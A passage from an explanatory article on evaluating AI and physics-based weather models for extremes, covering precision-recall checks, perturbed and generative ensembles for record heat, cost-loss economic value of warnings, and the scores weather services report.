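To address the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues ran two checks that don't select cases by their outcome alone. The first used precision–recall curves, where precision is 1 minus the false alarm ratio and recall is another name for POD. They shifted all of a model's forecasts by the same number of standard deviations, from −1.5 to 1.5, and calculated both scores after each shift. This shows how a model would score if its users treated it as more or less cautious. For heat, cold and wind, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, at every lead time.

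This is the study's best evidence that HRES's advantage goes beyond forecasting records more often. The evidence is weaker for wind than for heat because precision, like CSI, tends to rise with the base rate, and HRES's reference contained more than six times as many wind records as GraphCast's. The two references had nearly the same number of heat records (170,136 and 162,751), so the difference in base rates hardly affects the heat comparison.

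Shifting every forecast by the same number of standard deviations also can't correct errors that differ from place to place. If GraphCast is too cool in one valley and too warm in the next, the shift makes the forecast worse in one of the valleys. The recalibration in the two studies led by Biegert removes such errors because it fits each grid point separately. This difference may explain why HRES led clearly on the precision–recall curves but had no consistent lead after recalibration.

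In the second check, Zhang and colleagues scored only cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES again had the lower error, but these cases are only a small part of the comparison. They leave out any false alarm that only HRES gave. GraphCast forecast records much less often, so the check probably excluded many of HRES's false alarms over land.

### Adding noise to single-forecast AI models

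Comparing ensembles with each other avoids comparing a mean forecast with a single realistic one. The way to make an AI ensemble that takes the least computing is to run an existing single-forecast model many times from slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, a model from NVIDIA's FourCastNet family. They made 50-member ensembles for the August 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China, and also scored extremes worldwide against ERA5 on a 1-degree grid.

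The experiments altered the starting state in four ways. The simplest adds smooth random noise to each variable, typically 35% as large as the variable's normal variation. The second adds another kind of smooth noise, common in computer graphics. The other two are designed to find the changes that grow fastest. Each runs the model from the original state and from a slightly altered one, scales down the difference between the two forecasts, and uses it as the next alteration. After a few rounds, the alteration is concentrated where the weather is most sensitive to small errors.

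The elaborate methods of altering the initial conditions did no better than the noise. All four methods narrowed but did not close the gap with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with AIFS ENS, which was trained directly to produce good probabilities. The choice of AI model mattered more than the choice of method. The ensembles predicted extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

This would be expected if each ensemble member is still a kind of average. A network trained on squared error smooths whatever it can't predict at each step, regardless of the initial conditions. Varying those conditions spreads the members out, but each one still lacks the strong local peaks that smoothing removes.

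### AI ensembles and record heat

Networks designed to produce ensembles do much better. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen on heat over land in 2022, using HRES-fc0 as the main reference. They compared both networks with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with a statistically corrected version of that ensemble. The correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread separately for each grid cell and lead time.

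The table gives results for record heat. The first column is the reduction in Brier score relative to the uncorrected physics-based ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The second is the number of records that occurred divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities, so a value above 1 means the ensemble gave records too little probability.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records hotter than every member |
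|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Here the physics-based ensemble underpredicted heat records, which occurred 48% more often than its probabilities implied. Its members were too similar, especially at short lead times, and too many observations were warmer than every member. The statistical correction then gave records too much probability. The corrected ensemble nearly matched the AI ensembles on the share of records hotter than every member, but not on the Brier score, which also counts the probability given to records that didn't occur.

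The AI ensembles' advantage varied by region and forecast time. For records in Australia and the southern extratropics, WeatherGen improved on the physics-based ensemble by only 1–2%, and WeatherNext 2 by 9–12%. Both models' advantages were largest in Asia and the Americas. At weather stations, WeatherNext 2's improvement for records was 10% for forecasts three days ahead and 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead, which fell in daytime over most land. WeatherGen's improvements were 7% and 16%.

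One case was the European heatwave of 19 July 2022. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble underpredicted London's record temperature. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. For Brussels, the AI ensembles forecast too much heat at longer lead times and corrected this at shorter ones, while the physics-based ensemble was too cool throughout.

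ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so its current forecasts may be better than those of 2022. The ranking also depends on the reference data used to score the forecasts, as the mixed results against ERA5 showed.

### Smoothing and underprediction

An ensemble can avoid smoothing and still underpredict extreme heat. The physics-based ensemble, for example, had physically realistic members but gave heat records too little probability. An AI ensemble's members might likewise all look like real weather but never get hot enough, because the network was trained on few examples of such heat.

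For heat, the newer AI models seem to have removed most of both problems. The probabilities they gave for records added up to almost exactly the number of records that occurred. When a record occurred, the temperatures were distributed much as the ensembles had implied, so the models were not just forecasting many records that were too weak. By contrast, the single-forecast models forecast between 37% and 60% of the heat records over land in the same year.

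However, the agreement is with HRES-fc0, which was in both AI models' training data. At weather stations, about half of the heat records were higher than every AI ensemble member's forecast.

Most records are also broken by small margins. An ensemble could be well calibrated across all records and still fail on the few that beat the old one by several degrees, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the largest errors in the older models. And a value higher than any from 1979 to 2017 may not have been new to a model whose training included more recent years. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out trouble with weather beyond the training data. They conclude only that any such trouble doesn't currently make these AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat.

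Temperature is the easiest case because it varies smoothly from place to place. Wessel and colleagues studied heat, and they leave open whether the same models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rain. The single-forecast models did worst on wind, where even Aurora missed 90% of the records over land, and the heat study can't show whether the ensembles do better. Zhang's group is now running its tests on recent probabilistic AI models, according to Physics World.

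## Matching the score to the cost of being wrong

HRES gives many false alarms for record heat, while Aurora misses many record events. Which model is more useful depends on how much each kind of error costs the person acting on the forecast. The cost-loss model includes those costs in the comparison.

### When it pays to act

Suppose a poultry farmer can hire cooling equipment for $1,000 before a hot day. Without it, record heat would kill birds worth $10,000. Call the cost of protection *C* and the loss *L*. Protecting the birds costs *C* whatever the weather does. Leaving them unprotected costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

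*p* > *C*/*L*

which here means a chance above 10%. A neighbour who would have to pay $5,000 for the same protection should wait for a chance above 50%. If the forecast probability is 20%, the first farmer should act and the second should not. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives its users the same rule, and *GenCast* (2023) traces the model back to a 1952 paper by Thompson.

The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred 48% more often than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble implied. If an 8% forecast were too low by the same factor, the real chance would be about 12%, and the first farmer would wrongly do nothing.

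A single forecast gives no probability, so the simplest strategy is to protect whenever it predicts the event. Over *n* cases with *a* hits, *b* false alarms and *c* misses, the average expense is

*E* = [(*a* + *b*)*C* + *cL*] / *n*

Relative economic value compares this expense with two others. Someone who knows only the base rate *s* can either protect every time, at a cost of *C*, or never protect, at an average cost of *sL*. The cheaper of these is the baseline, *E*base. Someone with perfect forecasts would protect only when the event was coming, at an average cost of *sC*. The relative economic value is

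*V* = (*E*base − *E*) / (*E*base − *sC*)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing compared with the baseline has a value of 0. A user would do better to ignore a forecast with a negative value. An ECMWF article on decision-making explains how to convert this value into money. If perfect forecasts would save a company $1 million a year, a forecast with a value of 0.3 would save it $300,000.

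### HRES and Aurora on record heat

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES gave 152 warnings and missed 47 records, and Aurora gave 38 warnings and missed 73. These figures come from the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, but the cost calculation below does not. Counting expenses in units of *L*, the totals per 100 records are

HRES: 152 × *C*/*L* + 47

Aurora: 38 × *C*/*L* + 73

Never protecting: 100

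| *C*/*L* | Expense with HRES | Expense with Aurora | Value of HRES | Value of Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 74.9 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 77.4 | 80.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 107.8 | 88.2 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 168.6 | 103.4 | −3.43 | −0.17 |

Acting on HRES's warnings costs less than acting on Aurora's when *C*/*L* is below about 0.23. HRES gives 114 more warnings and catches 26 more records, so about 23% of the extra warnings are right, and they save money only if protection costs less than that share of the loss. Between 0.23 and about 0.71, acting on Aurora's warnings costs less. Above 0.71, never acting costs least, because only 71% of Aurora's warnings are right. For someone who has only HRES, acting on its warnings stops saving money at 0.35, because 35% of them are right.

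At the other extreme, paying for protection every day is cheapest only if *C*/*L* is around 0.001 or less, because records are so rare. Neither GraphCast nor Pangu-Weather is the cheapest guide at any ratio.

The same calculation for cold and wind records puts the switch from HRES to Aurora at a ratio of about 0.33. Adding the oceans and Antarctica barely changes the limits for heat, which become 0.22 and 0.72, but makes both forecasts much less valuable. At a ratio of 0.1, the value of HRES falls from 0.42 to 0.14 and that of Aurora from 0.26 to 0.11.

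ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, shows a similar pattern in some southern European cities. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared it with HRES for cities exposed to weather hazards. In those southern European cities, HRES caught more of the events, which suited users with cheap protection, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms, which suited users with expensive protection.

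### The costs implied by CSI and the Peirce score

Users for whom misses and false alarms are equally expensive should prefer Aurora to HRES for heat records, even though CSI gives the two errors equal weight and ranks HRES higher (0.27 against 0.24). A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss costs *L* − *C* more than protecting would have, so the errors cost the same when *C*/*L* is 0.5. At that ratio, only the total number of errors matters. Per 100 records, HRES makes 146 errors and Aurora makes 84. Never warning would produce 100 errors, so these users would do better with no forecast than with HRES.

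CSI gives a different ranking because it also increases with hits. At HRES's CSI, an extra warning raises the score if it has more than a 21% chance of being right, so CSI ranks these two models the same way a user with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.2 would.

The Peirce skill score, POD − *F*, corresponds to much cheaper protection. It equals *V* when *C*/*L* equals the base rate, and this is the highest value that a useful yes-or-no forecast can have for any user. For heat records, HRES would score about 0.53 and Aurora 0.27. But that large lead applies to users who can protect themselves for 0.3% of the possible loss or less. A farmer with a ratio of 0.4 would still get more value from Aurora.

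### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation treats every grid cell at every forecast time as a separate user with the same costs. A heatwave over 500 cells counts as 500 decisions, and a cell in an empty desert counts as much as one in a city. The figures also combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead, although a user who needs three days to prepare can't use a one-day forecast.

The model also assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If the cooling equipment would save only 60% of the birds, the farmer could prevent only $6,000 of the loss, and the chance at which it pays to act would rise from 10% to 17%. The loss in the model is also the same whatever the size of the event, so a record broken by a tenth of a degree does as much damage as one broken by five degrees.

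Users can also choose which forecast values trigger action. The farmer, for example, could hire the equipment whenever Aurora predicts a temperature within a degree of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that the models were about equally good at identifying days that might bring a record, so choosing a suitable trigger for each model might remove much of the difference between them. For its ensemble, *MW-Nowcast* reports the value at the probability trigger that works best for each cost-loss ratio. Evaluators should choose the trigger using data separate from the test cases.

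An ensemble suits a wider range of users because each can choose a different probability at which to act. In the ECMWF article, the physics-based ensemble was more valuable than HRES at every cost-loss ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an ensemble with a single forecast for temperatures above the local 90th percentile. One day ahead, the ensemble had value at ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, and the single forecast from 0.06 to 0.56. For strong winds, the peak value was 0.34 for the ensemble and 0.23 for the single forecast, and neither had value seven days or more ahead.

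Olivetti and colleagues made the costs more realistic by including losses that compound when extremes follow one another, and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often led to substantially different conclusions from those that forecast skill alone would suggest. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers the variability of losses and the risk of a very large total, as well as the average. A small firm might reasonably pay more on average to avoid a year that would bankrupt it.

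Many decisions also have more than two options. A city can open none, some or all of its cooling centres. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) extends the method to any set of actions and costs, with relative economic value as the special case of a yes-or-no decision. It also checks whether the costs that users expected from the forecast match the costs they incurred.

### What weather services measure

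Weather services have too many users to adopt a single cost-loss ratio, so they publish a set of scores. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes some of ECMWF's headline scores.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground, ensemble | Share of forecasts with a CRPS above 5 K |
| Rain, single forecast | Lead time at which skill on SEEPS falls below 45% |
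| Rain, ensemble | Lead time at which skill on CRPS falls below 10% |
| Strong wind, ensemble | ROC area for winds above the station's 95th percentile, four days ahead |
| Tropical cyclones, single forecast | Position error three days ahead |

The first score counts large errors whatever the weather, so a badly forecast mild day counts as much as a badly forecast heat record. Its yearly average has improved from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. The wind score tests the Extreme Forecast Index, which compares the ensemble with the model's own usual range of weather. It covers unusual winds, but a station exceeds its 95th percentile on about 18 days a year. The ROC area depends only on how well the index ranks the days, so it would not reveal forecast winds that were always too weak. The cyclone score measures position, and ECMWF reports errors in central pressure alongside it.

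The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) coordinates a regular exchange of scores between forecasting centres, which calculate them to agreed standards. Haiden and colleagues' comparisons from this exchange use average errors in pressure patterns, temperature and wind well above the ground. Each centre scores its forecasts against its own analysis and against weather balloons. The choice of reference matters in the tropics because smoother forecasts and analyses can lower RMSE. For tropical winds about 1.5 km up, ECMWF does not lead at short range when each centre uses its own analysis, but it has the smallest overall error against the balloons. The agreed standards make centres comparable on large-scale weather, but these scores do not measure which centre gives the best storm warnings.

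National services such as the US National Weather Service judge warnings more directly, using POD, FAR and CSI. These scores measure whether warnings were right, but not how much time they gave people to take shelter. Warning time therefore needs its own measure, and the average depends on whether missed tornadoes count as zero minutes. If three out of five tornadoes have 15 minutes' warning and two have none, the average is 9 minutes with the misses included and 15 without them. Forecasters can lengthen the average by warning earlier on weaker evidence, but this usually produces more false alarms, so warning time should be reported with FAR.

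Many services issue warnings at several levels, such as yellow, orange and red. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) proposes scoring these warnings with fixed measures of risk, which let a service decide in advance how probable an event must be to justify a warning.

### Why services keep several scores

A change to a model can improve one score and harm something it doesn't measure. ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved the ensemble's CRPS for one-day forecasts of wind near the ground by 12% in the northern winter. Forecasters later noticed that the ensemble's larger spread produced rather extreme scenarios in some members, and Haiden and colleagues expect ECMWF to reduce the spread somewhat. For rain, two scores that emphasise telling wet days from dry ones improved, but CRPS, which is more sensitive to the reliability of the probabilities, did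 not clearly improve.

McGovern and colleagues draw on the meteorologist Allan Murphy to explain why accuracy is not enough. Murphy held that a good forecast reflects the forecaster's best judgement, matches what happens and helps someone make a decision. An accurate forecast doesn't help its users if it predicts nothing that affects them. McGovern and colleagues conclude that no single score will work for every hazard, and they chose measures that forecasters and government agencies already use.

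### Scores for AI models in daily use

ECMWF routinely evaluates AIFS Single alongside its physics-based model. In 2025, the AI models' forecasts of the large-scale pattern stayed equally accurate for about eight hours longer than the physics-based model's. On anomaly correlation, AIFS Single and GraphCast scored between the physics-based single forecast and the smoother ensemble mean, so part of their lead could still come from smoothing. AIFS also predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than the physics-based model. ECMWF's published comparisons for AIFS ENS include CRPS for temperature from August 2025 to February 2026.

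These scores measure little about performance on extremes, so ECMWF has developed separate "scorecards for extremes". According to ECMWF (2026), the scorecards use threshold-weighted errors, the equitable threat score and the Peirce score. Evaluators can define an extreme by a percentile of 20 years of station observations or by a fixed amount, such as 50 mm of rain in 24 hours. Each scorecard gives the number of cases and marks statistically significant differences. An abstract for the European Meteorological Society's Annual Meeting describes applying the scorecards to AIFS and comparing AIFS ENS with the physics-based ensemble.

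Using both scores is helpful because the Peirce score encourages extra warnings, while threshold-weighted squared error discourages them. If a model leads on both, its lead doesn't depend on which of these a user prefers. In evaluation slides, ECMWF concluded that AIFS Single and AIFS ENS both capture extremes but miss the magnitude of some types. Counts at a low threshold may not show this fault.

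### What to report about a model's extremes

An evaluation should give readers enough information to recalculate the scores for their own costs. The table lists this information, using the heat records forecast by HRES as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Variable, place, period, grid and lead times | Temperature near the ground, land outside Antarctica, 2022, quarter-degree grid, 1 to 10 days ahead |
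| Threshold | The value and the data behind it | Highest ERA5 value for each cell and month, 1979–2017 |
| Base rate | Share of scored cases in which the event occurred | Probably 0.3% or less |
| Truth data | Source of the observed events | HRES-fc0 |
| All four counts | Hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives | 53 hits, 47 misses and 99 false alarms per 100 records, with over 30,000 correct negatives |
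| Trivial baseline | Scores for always and never warning | CSI of 0.003 or less for always warning, 0 for never |
| Uncertainty | Number of separate events and a suitable error range | One year of data, with error ranges that treat neighbouring errors as independent |

The base rate and the number of correct negatives in this example are estimates based on another study's count of records. Biegert and colleagues' results table gives the miss rate, false alarm ratio and frequency bias. From these we can calculate the hits, misses and false alarms per 100 records, but not the correct negatives.

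When two reference data sets disagree, evaluators should report scores against both. Wessel and colleagues also corrected the Brier score for the disagreement between ERA5 and HRES-fc0, treating it as random mistakes in classifying events. With this correction, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat extremes whichever data set was the reference. But the disagreement is partly systematic, especially in mountains, so forecasts still need to be checked against weather stations.

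Error ranges should account for hot days coming in runs. Wessel and colleagues used a moving-block bootstrap, which builds many artificial samples from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive days and recalculates the score for each sample. Keeping the days in blocks preserves much of the link between one day of a heatwave and the next. They also ran 420 significance tests on combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time. At the usual 5% level, about 21 of these would appear significant by chance even if the models were equally good. After they corrected for this, all 420 differences from the physics-based ensemble remained significant.
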